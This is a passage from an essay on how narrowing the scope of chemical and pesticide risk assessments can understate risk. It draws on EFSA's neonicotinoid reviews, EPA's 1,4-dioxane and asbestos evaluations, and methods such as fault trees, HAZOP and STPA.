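At the time, the standard first test for bees lasted only a few days. Laboratory staff gave adult honeybees a single dose, either in food or on the body, and usually counted the dead after 48 hours. Assessors then divided the amount that a farmer would apply, in grams per hectare, by the dose that killed half the bees, in micrograms per bee. A result below 50 suggested a low risk. For example, if farmers sprayed 50 grams per hectare of an insecticide with a lethal dose of 2 micrograms, the calculation would be:

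50 ÷ 2 = 25

The short tests correctly showed that neonicotinoids were extremely toxic to bees. Four or five billionths of a gram of clothianidin or thiamethoxam per bee, taken in food, kills about half the bees that receive it. But the risk calculation suited sprays, and coated seeds under the soil seemed to expose bees to little insecticide. Although assessors could ask for cage and field trials, the first test did not cover larvae, wild bees or small doses that continue for weeks.

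Bees did come into contact with neonicotinoid seed coatings. In spring 2008, sowing machines in south-western Germany blew out dust from maize seed coated with clothianidin. The dust settled on flowering plants and poisoned more than 11,000 honeybee colonies. Bees could also take in small amounts of neonicotinoids over long periods from the pollen and nectar of treated crops, and these amounts could do harm without killing a bee directly. In 2012, French researchers led by Mickaël Henry attached radio tags to honeybees and found that those given a nonlethal dose of thiamethoxam failed to return to the hive more often than untreated bees, an effect that a two-day count of dead bees in a cage would not have revealed.

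EFSA published new guidance on bees in 2013, and the EU stopped most uses of three neonicotinoids (clothianidin, imidacloprid and thiamethoxam) on crops that attract bees. The Commission later asked EFSA to reassess their use as seed treatments and granules and told it to use the 2013 guidance, so this time the request widened the scope. EFSA reported on thiamethoxam in its *Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment for bees* (2018) and on clothianidin in a second review with the same main title.

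The reviews covered bumblebees and solitary bees as well as honeybees. Their protection goal was that the insecticide should reduce the strength of a honeybee colony at the edge of a treated field by no more than 7%, even at a high predicted exposure. The limit for bumblebee colonies and solitary bee populations was also 7%. EFSA combined literature searches with an open call for data, which brought in 376 contributions. It identified 968 experiments and appraised 588 in detail.

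| Pathway | Clothianidin | Thiamethoxam |
|---|---|---|
| Pollen and nectar | Low risk in some cases, high in others | Low risk in some cases, high in others |
| Dust from sowing | High risk to honeybees and bumblebees for outdoor uses other than beet | Low risk in permanent greenhouses; otherwise high or unresolved |
| Puddles (honeybees only) | Low risk | Low risk |
| Droplets that plants exude (honeybees only) | Low risk for winter cereals, sugar beet and potatoes; high for other uses | Low risk for sugar beet; high for other uses |
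| Surface water (honeybees only) | EFSA could not assess it | EFSA could not assess it |

In most of the cases where EFSA could use field studies to assess pollen and nectar, the data neither demonstrated a low risk nor indicated a clear high risk, so the reviews do not show that every use of these insecticides harmed bee colonies. Where EFSA had no suitable toxicity data for wild bees, it assumed that a tenth of the dose harmful to honeybees would harm them. This crude assumption let EFSA include wild bees without waiting for new tests, and EFSA labelled the result as a screening. The evidence about dust is more worrying, because EFSA found a high risk for many outdoor uses through a pathway that the calculation for sprays did not cover.

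The EU restricted the three neonicotinoids to greenhouses in 2018. According to *Bee Guidance Document Saga*, Simon Delso's presentation for the beekeepers' group BeeLife, assessors also applied the 2013 method to sulfoxaflor, a newer insecticide that the EU restricted to greenhouses in 2022. But member states never adopted the guidance in full for routine use. In July 2019 their experts approved a Commission proposal on criteria for assessing risks to bees, Agence Europe reported. Delso says that the proposal left out long-term toxicity and toxicity to larvae, and that the European Parliament vetoed it for falling short of the law.

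EFSA's *Bees and pesticides* explains that the Commission had also asked EFSA in 2019 to revise the guidance. EFSA published the new version in May 2023. It covers bumblebees, solitary bees, larvae, long-term toxicity and some sublethal effects. According to *Changes to EFSA’s guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products*, from the testing laboratory Fera, it no longer covers exposure through water. The grounds for that exclusion are worth checking, because the 2018 reviews had found a high risk from plant droplets for many uses.

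Three years later, the new guidance still did not govern pesticide approvals. In May 2026 Williams explained that regulators could endorse it only after the EU had changed the data that companies must submit and the principles for judging that data. The Commission had given member states its final texts, and a vote was possible in June. The Council and Parliament would then have three months to examine the changes, followed by a two-year transition. Even with a vote in June, the new requirements would probably not apply fully until the second half of 2028, 15 years after the first guidance.

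### The case for standard tests

Standard tests let regulators compare chemicals and check one laboratory's results against another's. They also reduce animal use, because OECD countries generally accept one another's guideline studies and companies need not repeat the same rat experiment for each market. A fixed protocol also limits a company's freedom to choose test conditions. EPA had asked for the fenamidone study in a strain of rat that had shown effects on brain weight in earlier tests, but Bayer submitted one in a different strain. Mie and Rudén warn that companies could exploit such flexibility to make an effect harder to detect.

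Roberts, Boeckman and colleagues (2020), in *Sublethal Endpoints in Non-target Organism Testing for Insect-Active GE Crops*, defend using death as the main outcome in early tests of genetically modified crops that kill insects. Death is easy to measure, seldom ambiguous and clearly related to population size, whereas regulators may not know what a change in learning or feeding behaviour means for a wild population. Laboratories also usually test several times the dose expected in the field. If the insects survive, a subtler effect at the field dose is less likely.

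Three of the paper's 14 authors worked for companies that develop pest-control products, but their argument is reasonable for the crops they mainly had in mind. Those crops, which companies have long sold, contain bacterial toxins that affect a narrow range of insects, and regulators know a good deal about how the toxins work. Roberts and colleagues also recommend measuring growth, development or reproduction when a product acts slowly or affects growth in the target pest.

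Their argument is much less persuasive for neonicotinoids. A short test at a high dose does not reproduce weeks of low doses, and a caged bee does not have to find its way home. The effect on navigation also has a fairly clear ecological consequence, because the colony loses any bee that fails to return. A standard test is good evidence about the outcome it measures, but assessors need a separate reason to think that this outcome is the one that matters.

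### Why gaps persist

Assessors may leave out a harm because nobody has tested for it. The finished assessment then reports no problem, so there is little reason to pay for a test. EPA tells pesticide assessors that when information is limited, they may either suspend the work until they have enough or state the uncertainty clearly. Stating the uncertainty keeps the harm in the assessment, but someone still has to order the test to get the missing data.

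Narrowing by access can also prolong narrowing by convenience. Scientists are developing cheaper tests for developmental neurotoxicity that do not use whole animals, and they need chemicals with known effects to check whether the tests work. Mie and Rudén point out that a company that withholds a study showing harm deprives these scientists of such an example. Narrowing by convenience can in turn limit access. Roberts and colleagues found that laboratories often record sublethal effects but that summaries leave them out, partly because guidelines treat death as the main outcome. Later assessors may then have no access to those measurements.

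Old gaps can last for decades because companies renewing an approval usually do new studies only if regulators add a requirement or identify a specific gap. When Mie and Rudén wrote, the EU had 318 approved active substances, not counting microorganisms and some low-risk ones, and only four had received their first approval in the previous five years. In September 2026 member states backed initial approvals of 15 years and renewals of 25 years for most substances, according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers*, but they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. The Commission's proposal would give many substances approvals with no time limit but let regulators select some for review when new guidance appears, according to the EFSA minutes. That safeguard would help only if the guidance arrived and regulators used it. The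 bee guidance gives some reason for doubt, because the EU had planned to decide on the necessary rule changes in 2025 but kept postponing the vote, according to PAN Europe.

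## Whether a narrower scope understates risk

When assessors leave a harm or a pathway out of the scope, it is natural to suppose that the risk they report will be too low. That is often right, but the argument for it has four premises:

1. The total risk is the sum of the risks from every harm and pathway.
2. None of the omitted terms is negative.
3. Assessors have not overstated the included terms by enough to make up for the omitted ones.
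4. Readers take the partial figure for the whole.

If the first three conditions hold, the reported figure is too low. The fourth determines whether anyone is misled, because a correct figure for part of a risk does little harm if everyone understands that it covers only part.

### One worker and four results

Suppose a woman lives near the plant where she works. Each day she takes in 0.6 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight at work, 0.3 from her drinking water and 0.4 from a consumer product. Toxicologists judge a daily dose of 1 to be safe because higher doses damage the liver. If assessors cover all three pathways, her hazard quotient is:

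(0.6 + 0.3 + 0.4) ÷ 1 = 1.3

If they cover only her work, it is 0.6. The first result signals concern and the second doesn't, even though the measurements and addition are correct in both cases.

Now suppose the chemical also damages nerves, and the safe dose for that harm is 0.1. Both quotients rise tenfold.

| Pathways covered | Liver damage (safe dose 1) | Nerve damage (safe dose 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
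| Work, water and product | 1.3 | 13 |
| Work only | 0.6 | 6 |

Dropping a pathway subtracts its contribution from the result, while changing the endpoint multiplies the whole result. Assessors who choose nerve damage get a result above 1 from her exposure at work alone, but those who choose liver damage get one only if they include all three pathways.

The choice of endpoint doesn't always matter more than the choice of pathway. Changing the endpoint can make only a modest difference. For example, the workplace limits for TCE that EPA derived from heart defects and from autoimmune effects differed by less than a factor of four. Omitting a pathway can also exclude someone's only exposure. A neighbour who drinks the same water and uses the same product, but has never worked at the plant, takes in 0.7, and a workplace assessment would not cover the neighbour at all.

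### Two substances that EPA assessed twice

EPA has evaluated 1,4-dioxane and asbestos first under a narrow scope and then a wider one. 1,4-Dioxane is a solvent that also forms as a by-product when factories make some detergents and plastics.

| | 1,4-dioxane | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluation (2020) | 24 uses, with an unreasonable risk to workers in 13 | 32 continuing uses of one fibre type, with an unreasonable risk in 16 |
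| Added in 2024 | Ten uses, drinking water, outdoor air and more by-products | Asbestos already in buildings and products, its future disposal, five more fibre types and harms other than cancer |
| New findings of risk | People whose drinking water comes from polluted rivers and lakes; more groups of workers | Builders, firefighters, home renovators, workers' families and people near demolition sites |
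| Examined but not a significant source of risk | Groundwater polluted by landfills or fracking | Asbestos that nobody disturbs; effects on the environment |

According to EPA's *Unreasonable Risk Determination for 1,4-Dioxane* (2024), the agency left drinking water and outdoor air out of the 2020 evaluation because other environmental laws could cover them. It assessed swimmers because it had not yet recommended safe levels of the chemical for recreational water. The evaluation therefore covered people who swallowed river water while swimming but not people who drank tap water from the same river every day, even though ordinary water treatment does not readily remove 1,4-dioxane. Reviewers pointed out this gap at the time.

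When EPA added drinking water, it modelled concentrations where public water systems draw from rivers and lakes. In 20 systems, serving about 2.1 million people, it estimated an extra lifetime cancer risk for adults above 1 in a million, the strict end of the range EPA uses for the general public. In five of those systems, serving 834,000 people, the estimate was above 1 in 100,000. If everyone served by the 20 systems were exposed to those concentrations, there would be at least nine or ten extra cancers over their lifetimes. That is few for such a large population, but the 2020 evaluation could not have detected any of them.

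In both evaluations, EPA judged that people could use detergents at home without an unreasonable risk from breathing the chemical or getting it on their skin. But detergents go down the drain, and in 2024 EPA found that they contribute significantly to the risk from drinking water. The new finding came from evaluating what happens to the detergents after use, and the estimate for the person doing the laundry had not changed.

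This comparison isolates the effect of scope fairly well for drinking water, because EPA reused its 2020 toxicology and the new finding therefore came from exposures, not new evidence about the chemical. It does so less well for workers, because between the two evaluations EPA also stopped assuming that workers wear protective equipment and replaced separate verdicts on each use with one verdict on the chemical. Industrial and commercial use of spray polyurethane foam, for example, was counted as contributing to the risk only because EPA dropped the assumption about equipment. Comparing the number of risky uses before and after would therefore overstate the effect of the wider scope.

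EPA's first asbestos evaluation covered only chrysotile, the one fibre type that companies still imported. *Nontechnical Summary of the Risk Evaluation for Asbestos Part 1* (EPA, 2020) lists 32 uses, involving products such as gaskets and vehicle brakes. After the Ninth Circuit's 2019 ruling on legacy uses, EPA added a second part covering floor tiles, pipe wraps, insulation and other old materials. EPA (2024) also considered harms other than cancer, the only harm evaluated in Part 1.

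EPA (2024) found that these old materials can endanger people who cut, sand or demolish them, and others exposed to the dust, including family members who handle a worker's clothes. The risk falls quickly with distance. In one of EPA's central estimates, a person who lives near a waste-handling site until age 20 has an extra lifetime cancer risk of about 300 in a million at 10 metres from the site and about 3.5 in a million at 100 metres.

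Adding the new endpoint made less difference than adding nerve damage did in the invented example. At 60 metres from the same kind of site, the central estimate of cancer risk was still about 12 times the strictest benchmark. For the other harms, such as thickening of the lining around the lungs, the point of departure was 865 times the estimated exposure, above the ratio of 300 that EPA considers sufficient. Part 1 had already used a very sensitive endpoint, so its main omissions were people and places.

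### Adding the risks

The first premise holds when the terms being added are doses of one chemical that harm the same organ in the same person. The worker's liver receives all 1.3 milligrams, even if different laws or assessments cover different parts of the dose. In practice, doses from different routes can be harder to add because the body may absorb less of a chemical through the skin than through the lungs, so toxicologists have to convert the doses first.

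Quotients for different harms don't add in this way. 1,4-Dioxane can damage both the liver and the lining of the nose, but a quotient of 0.6 for one and 0.5 for the other doesn't mean that a person has exceeded the safe dose for either harm. Probabilities are easier to combine, because if two independent cancer risks are both small, the chance of getting at least one of the cancers is very nearly their sum.

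EPA (2024) tested how much it matters to add asbestos exposures together. It added up only exposures that passed on their own, with a lifetime cancer risk below 1 in a million, for people who might have several. For someone who handles dusty clothes from a job repairing old machinery and also cuts or sands asbestos products at home, the two central risk estimates together exceeded the benchmark. For harms other than cancer, typical exposures from work, dusty clothes, home projects and nearby releases did not add up to a concern. But a home renovator who did every kind of project that passed on its own would exceed the benchmark even with low exposure in each.

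The analysis assumes that one person could do all these things, and EPA did not estimate how many people do. If assessors added the highest exposure from every pathway, the total would apply to almost no one. They need to know which exposures occur in the same people. For example, someone who works at a plant might also drink tap water drawn from downstream of it.

Overlap matters less if the aim is to estimate how many people will be harmed. Cancers among firefighters and home renovators both belong in that total even if nobody is in both groups, so the first premise is very hard to dispute for this purpose.

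### Terms below zero

Leaving out an exposure can't inflate the estimate of total exposure, because exposure is never negative, but leaving out a beneficial effect can inflate the estimate of net harm. Chlorine in drinking water, for example, forms by-products that may cause cancer, but it also kills the germs that cause cholera. An assessment of the by-products alone would estimate the cancer risk reasonably well but would be a very poor guide to whether a town should stop chlorinating.

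US chemicals law keeps most such benefits out of the evaluation, though EPA can consider them later when it chooses restrictions. The second premise therefore holds for most of the evaluations discussed here, but fails if someone treats a list of harms as a full account of a chemical's effects on health.

A narrower scope may also not understate risk when the risk is expressed as an average or percentage. EPA found an unreasonable risk in 16 of the 32 asbestos uses in Part 1, or half. Part 2 lists 25 more categories of use, of which 7 contribute significantly to the risk. The combined total is 23 out of 57, or about 40%. The wider scope identified more people at risk, but the share of dangerous uses fell. This percentage means little because it depends on how EPA groups the uses, but a reader who relied on it would conclude that asbestos had become safer.

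### Caution as a substitute for scope

Defenders of a narrow scope can reply that assessors overestimate on purpose. They often assume high exposures and divide doses by safety factors, so a risk estimate that omits a few pathways may still be higher than the true total risk.

Whether this works depends on which part of the assessment is cautious. Suppose assessors have overestimated what the invented worker takes in at the plant. Her true total is still at least 0.7, because she gets that much from water and the consumer product. The workplace assessment's figure of 0.6 would therefore be too low even if she took in nothing at work.

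Caution about the safe dose is more effective because it applies to every pathway. If the true safe dose for the liver were 3 instead of 1, her true quotient would be 1.3 ÷ 3, or about 0.43. The reported 0.6 would then be too high, even though it leaves out two pathways.

Toxicologists add safety factors for reasons other than missing exposure pathways. For long-term harm from 1,4-dioxane, EPA requires a factor of 30 to allow for differences between animals and people and among people, with no allowance for missing pathways. An assessor who relies on the factor to cover those pathways is assuming that people vary less than it provides for.

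The same evaluation also contains a cautious assumption that could offset some omitted exposures. EPA first assumed that a factory's discharge reached drinking-water intakes without any further dilution in the river, which gave a 95th-percentile estimate of lifetime cancer risk of nearly 5 in 1,000. When EPA assumed the average dilution, to 1% of the original concentration, the estimate fell to about 5 in 100,000. A hundredfold overestimate could more than compensate for omitting several minor sources of pollution in the same water, but not for omitting a worker's exposure from breathing the solvent.

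Other assumptions in the draft understated the risk. EPA had used average water consumption and 33 years of exposure. Its reviewers asked it to consider people who drink more water and people exposed for a lifetime. For pollution from household and commercial drains, assuming lifetime exposure raised the highest estimate from about 6 in 100,000 to 14 in 100,000, and assuming high water consumption raised it to as much as 23 in 100,000. EPA cited these increases when it decided that drains contribute significantly to the risk.

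The third premise is therefore the least certain of the first three, and assessors have to check it case by case. It is most likely to hold when the omitted pathway exposes different people than the assessed pathways do, because overestimating one person's exposure does not protect another person.

### The fault-tree experiments

The last premise concerns psychology. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches, and engineers use it to estimate how likely a failure is. In *Fault Trees*, the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how the layout of such a tree affects people's estimates, using the example of a car that fails to start. They described the groups and results in more detail in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

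The psychologists showed one group of college students a tree with six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch was labelled "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees that were each missing three of the named branches. They told all three groups that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility. The students then estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

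Students who noticed the missing branches should have moved those branches' share to "all other problems". In the first shortened tree, for example, "all other problems" should have received the 7.8% it had in the full tree plus the 39% that the first group gave to the three missing branches.

| Group | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share expected if people allowed for the missing branches |
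|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or other engine problems | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students who saw the first shortened tree moved only about a sixth of the missing share to "all other problems". They spread the rest over the branches they could see, which raised the battery's share from 26% to 43%. A second study gave similar results, and people who saw a shortened tree also thought a starting failure from any cause was less likely than people who saw the full tree. This is the closest result to the fourth premise, since leaving out branches lowered their estimate of the whole risk.

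The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues described them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share, compared with 16% for the students who saw the same tree, though the groups were too small to put much weight on the difference. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later comparison of experts and laymen, supports a middle view. Its more knowledgeable participants were more accurate and less biased, but they still did not allow fully for what was missing.

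Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three of the explanations psychologists have proposed. The first is availability, where people judge something to be rare when examples don't come to mind. The second is ambiguity, where a person might file a missing cause under one of the remaining branches. The third is credibility, where people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. Russo and Kolzow tested these by varying how credible the story behind the tree was and by separately observing which causes people could think of.

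If ambiguity explains the effect, the questionnaire partly produced it. But ambiguity can hardly explain the second study, because moving a cause from one branch to another should not change the estimate for all causes together. If credibility explains the effect, the error is more forgivable, since it is usually sensible to assume that an expert has listed the important causes, and readers of a government assessment have even more reason to assume so. If availability is the main cause, a general warning that the scope is incomplete will not help much, because readers still have to think of the missing items themselves.

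The participants were students and mechanics estimating car trouble, whereas officials have a technical staff and time to ask questions. The experiments also used the answers of people who saw the full diagram as the standard, and those answers may have been wrong too. The experiments are still good evidence that people tend to underrate what a diagram omits, and they suggest that assessors should name the omissions. EPA did this in its asbestos announcement, stating that it had not assessed talc in personal care products and warning readers not to apply its findings to them.

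### Reasons for accepting a narrower scope

Some omissions are too small to matter. An assessor can justify leaving them out with a rough upper limit on each one. Suppose the included pathways give a quotient of 0.6, and the assessor wants to drop five others that can contribute no more than 0.05 each. The true total is then at most:

0.6 + (5 × 0.05) = 0.85

The five can safely go. Ten of them would raise the limit to 1.1, and the assessor would have to look more closely.

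The risk from a pathway can also be trivial in one place but not in another. EPA's estimates of the cancer risk from 1,4-dioxane in household and commercial wastewater ranged from about 2 in 100 billion to 6 in 100,000, depending mainly on how many people used the drains and how much water flowed in the river. An assessor who looked only at a small town on a large river would have had good reason to dismiss the pathway, but that conclusion would not have applied to a city on a stream.

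When another law already lowers an exposure, it is better to include the pathway and estimate the exposure that remains. EPA did much the same in its second asbestos evaluation, assuming that existing rules reduced exposure where they applied and using high estimates for situations they did not cover. The federal air rules on asbestos during renovation and demolition exempt residential buildings with four or fewer homes, and workplace rules may not protect a self-employed renovator. Someone who knew only that asbestos was heavily regulated would probably not have guessed that small residential buildings were exempt.

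After including a pathway in a risk assessment, regulators still have to decide which law to use to control it. For 1,4-dioxane, EPA planned to restrict the chemical under TSCA first and then see whether the remaining risk warranted action under the drinking-water law.

The objection about delay is harder to answer, because people remain exposed while assessors widen their scope. EPA's asbestos evaluation gives this objection some support. EPA released Part 1 separately so that it could start regulating the continuing uses, and it banned them in March 2024, eight months before finishing Part 2. Waiting to complete a single evaluation would probably have delayed the ban.

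Yet the narrow scope did not make protection quick. EPA had two years to regulate asbestos after it finished Part 1 in December 2020, and it took more than three. The ban also did not protect builders demolishing old walls that contain asbestos. There is even less sign that a narrow scope saved time for 1,4-dioxane. Almost four years after the narrow evaluation found a risk to workers, EPA still had not proposed restrictions, and it had spent part of that time filling the gaps in the evaluation. The best answer to the objection is to assess the largest and clearest risks first and commit publicly to a date for the rest. For asbestos, EPA needed a court ruling before it took on the second part.

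### When narrowing does not understate risk

A narrow scope can lead to the same conclusion as a wide one if the omitted pathways turn out to be minor. EPA evaluated the risks of 1,2-dichloroethane, a raw material for PVC plastic, to workers, consumers, the general population and the environment. It found an unreasonable risk only to workers, in 15 uses (National Law Review, *EPA Releases Final Risk Evaluation for 1,2-Dichloroethane*, 2026). For 1,3-butadiene, which manufacturers use in synthetic rubber, EPA examined 30 uses and found a risk to workers in 11 of them, but none to consumers, neighbours or the environment (Mondaq, *EPA Publishes Final Risk Evaluation For 1,3-Butadiene*, 2026).

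If EPA had looked only at workers, it would have reached the same verdict on both chemicals and identified the same uses. But it could not have told people living beside the plants that it had checked their exposure and found no unreasonable risk, and it could not have known beforehand that leaving them out would be harmless.

Omitting pathways also leaves the verdict unchanged when the included ones already exceed the threshold. If the invented worker's intake at the plant were 1.2, an assessment of work alone would correctly signal concern. But it would still understate her risk, and a manager who cut her intake at work to just under 1 would wrongly think the problem was solved.

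Narrowing the scope does the least harm when people only need to compare options that leave the omitted pathways unchanged. Suppose the plant can choose between two ventilation systems, one that would cut the worker's intake at the plant from 0.6 to 0.4 and another that would cut it to 0.2. Neither affects her intake from water or the consumer product, so an assessment of work alone ranks them correctly. But it can't establish whether the weaker system is good enough. The workplace quotients of 0.4 and 0.2 both look safe, so the plant might reasonably buy the cheaper system. With water and the consumer product included, the quotients are 1.1 and 0.9, so only the stronger system keeps her total below 1.

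## Methods for checking that a scope is complete

An assessor can put an upper limit on an omitted pathway, or warn readers about it, only after somebody has noticed that it is missing. Nobody can prove that a scope contains everything that matters, because that would require comparing it with a full list of possible harms and pathways, which assessors don't have. They can only test a scope by looking for omissions, and if they find none, how reassuring that is depends on how well they searched.

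Some parts of a scope allow a stricter test. Suppose a factory buys 100 tonnes of a solvent a year, and its products, waste and measured emissions account for 96. Either one of the measurements is wrong or 4 tonnes are leaving by a pathway nobody has identified. This kind of accounting can expose a missing pathway, but it can't reveal a harm nobody has thought of.

### Completeness uncertainty

Engineers who estimate the risk of reactor accidents treat incompleteness as a separate kind of uncertainty. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, distinguishes completeness uncertainty from parameter uncertainty and model uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers in a model, such as how often a pump fails to start. Model uncertainty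 concerns the choice between several defensible ways of representing something, such as how a pump's seals behave when they lose cooling. Completeness uncertainty comes from contributors to risk that are not in the model.

Analysts know about some of these omissions but not others. The known ones may include accidents during a shutdown, when only accidents at full power were studied, or earthquakes. Analysts also typically leave out the effects of ageing equipment and of how a company is organised, partly because experts don't agree on how to model them.

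Drouin and colleagues recommend addressing a known omission by extending the model or by using a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that the omission is too small to matter. Neither is possible for an unknown omission, so regulators have to rely on safety margins, and on monitoring the plant and correcting problems as they appear.

Error bars usually cover only uncertainty about what is in the model. An analyst who is unsure how often a pump fails can repeat the calculation with many failure rates and report the range of results. But if the model leaves out earthquakes, none of those results account for them.

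### Lists of harms and events

The simplest test is to compare the scope with someone else's list. EPA's *Generic Ecological Assessment Endpoints (GEAEs) for Ecological Risk Assessment* (2003) provides one for ecological harms. An assessor decides whether each generic endpoint is relevant to the case and, if so, makes it specific. An endpoint about endangered species, for example, might become the survival of one kind of mussel in one river. The assessor then adds any harms particular to the site or the hazard.

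EPA put an endpoint on the list only if it was useful in the agency's decisions, practical to estimate and well defined. EPA judged usefulness from existing laws, policies and precedents, so the list probably omits harms that none of them covers. It probably also omits harms that are very hard to estimate. EPA warns that the list is neither exhaustive nor mandatory, and says the agency's mandate is broad enough to support new endpoints. An assessor who has considered every entry has therefore checked the scope mainly against harms that EPA already recognises and can estimate.

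Designers of nuclear waste repositories use longer lists, because they have to consider what could happen to buried waste over 10,000 years or more. The entries are features (such as fractures in the rock), events (such as earthquakes) and processes (such as the slow corrosion of a container). The intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Features, Events and Processes (IFEP) List* (2019) has 268 entries, including group headings. They cover outside influences such as climate, the waste package, the repository, the surrounding rock, and the people and wildlife that a leak could reach. National programmes often check their own lists against it to show that those lists are complete.

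The US government used this approach for Yucca Mountain, its proposed repository in Nevada. *Yucca Mountain Feature, Event, and Process (FEP) Analysis* explains that analysts compiled a list of features, events and processes, screened every entry, and built scenarios from those they could not exclude. They had to give a reason for each exclusion. For example, they could rule out a tsunami because the site is far inland, but they had to keep water seeping through fractured rock.

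*Hazards and scenarios examined for the Yucca Mountain disposal system* (Rechard, Freeze and Perry, 2014) traces how the list grew for an assessment in 2000.

| Source | Entries added |
|---|---|
| Draft international database, with lists from five disposal programmes and the Nuclear Energy Agency | 1,261 |
| Earlier reports on Yucca Mountain | 292 |
| Workshops for the project's own investigators and analysts | 82 |
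| Specialists writing reports about the entries | 13 |
| Meetings with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its reviews | 8 |

Analysts later reorganised the list. For the 2008 licence application they screened 374 entries, excluded 222 and kept 152.

The workshops were especially useful for finding hazards specific to the project. Of the 82 entries they added, 40 concerned spent fuel owned by the Department of Energy and 18 concerned criticality, an accidental nuclear chain reaction in the waste. The later rounds added fewer entries, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the search was nearly finished, because the rounds involved different people and probably different amounts of effort.

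Checking one list against another is also somewhat circular, because the Nuclear Energy Agency revised the international list after reviewing national ones, and national programmes use the international list to check their own. A hazard that every programme had overlooked would be missing from both. Lists also go out of date. When the agency surveyed its members in 2010, many worried that the 2000 version no longer reflected current practice. The agency finished a full revision in 2019 and made a minor update in 2024.

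A chance discovery sometimes leads analysts to fill a gap in a scope. In 1971 officials discovered many old drill holes at a salt mine in Lyons, Kansas, less than a year after tentatively choosing it for radioactive waste. According to Rechard and colleagues, it was partly because of this experience that US analysts considered early on that somebody might drill into a repository by mistake. Analysts in several other countries considered this much later or not at all.

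A written reason for each exclusion is useful because the reason can stop being true. Early designs for Yucca Mountain put small waste packages in holes in the tunnel floor, where earthquakes seemed to matter little. Designers later chose large packages that would lie in the open tunnels, where an earthquake could drop rock on them. Analysts then brought earthquakes back into the assessment.

Once analysts have settled on a list of events, they can be sure of covering every combination of them, but this doesn't show that the list itself is complete. Volcanic activity and earthquakes, for example, give four combinations: volcanic activity alone, earthquakes alone, both, or neither. In general, *n* events give 2ⁿ combinations, so ten events give 1,024.

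### HAZOP: guide words for each part of a plant

A general list is less useful for hazards that depend on how one particular pipe joins another, so chemical engineers often look for these with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team goes through a plant's drawings and uses a fixed set of guide words to imagine how each part could depart from its design. The usual words are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than".

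Suppose a truck delivers liquid ammonia to a storage tank through a hose, and the higher pressure in the truck pushes the ammonia across. The team would work like this:

1. Choose one part of the plant, here the hose and its valves, and agree on what it should do.
2. Choose a property, such as flow or pressure, and combine it with a guide word.
3. Ask what could cause that departure from the design and what would follow.
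4. Note the existing safeguards and assign someone to deal with any remaining problem.
5. Repeat with the next word, property and part.

| Guide word and property | Possible cause | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No flow | The driver has left a valve closed | A delay, and perhaps a hurried attempt to fix it |
| More pressure | An operator closes the valves at both ends, and the trapped liquid warms and expands | The hose bursts |
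| Reverse flow | The storage tank has warmed up, so its pressure is higher than the truck's | Ammonia flows back and overfills the truck |
| Other than ammonia | The wrong truck has connected to the hose | A dangerous mixture in the tank |

A HAZOP team with seven guide words, five properties and 40 parts would have 1,400 combinations to consider. Many would make no sense and could be dismissed in a few seconds each, but the total helps explain why a HAZOP is both thorough and tiring.

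The words only prompt questions, and the team has to know enough to answer them. If nobody on the team knows that ammonia corrodes brass, a brass fitting may not come up as a possible cause of a leak. The method also starts from the designer's intentions, so a team is less likely to notice harm from a plant that works as designed, such as the effect on workers of breathing small routine emissions for 20 years.

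### STPA: how each control action could be unsafe

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) begins with the people and devices that control a system. Engineers have used it widely in aviation, cars, railways and defence. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, which proposes the method for AI companies, describes four stages:

1. The team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the ammonia delivery, a loss might be the death of a neighbour and the hazard a cloud of ammonia drifting off the site.
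2. The team draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives each instruction and what information comes back. An operator controls the valves, for instance, and gets information from a gauge and from the driver.
3. For every control action, the team asks whether it could be unsafe in any of four ways.
4. The team works out why each unsafe action might occur.

The third stage might look like this for one action, closing the shut-off valve during a leak.

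| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The operator does not close the valve and the leak continues |
| Someone takes it and it causes a hazard | Closing the valve traps liquid ammonia in a pipe, which bursts as the liquid warms |
| Someone takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The operator closes the valve after most of the ammonia has escaped |
| It lasts for the wrong length of time | A colleague reopens the valve before anyone has repaired the hose |

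At the fourth stage, the team might realise that the operator could fail to close the valve because the operator and the driver each thought closing it was the other's job. No equipment has to break, so a team that considers only faulty equipment could easily miss this.

Mylius argues that older methods such as HAZOP, which divide a system into parts, can miss dangers that arise from how the parts interact. This is plausible, but STPA also has gaps. If the team lists deaths and injuries as losses but forgets harm to the river next to the plant, the later stages are unlikely to add it. The analysis will also omit a contractor who services the valves at night unless someone includes them in the control structure. Most control actions can be unsafe in several ways, so the team gets a long list of unsafe actions with no indication of which are likely.

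Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. If the company had known earlier about the defects they found, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is decent evidence that the method finds real problems with modest effort. But the comparison was with incidents that had already happened, so we can't tell from it what share of all the defects the engineers found.

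### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

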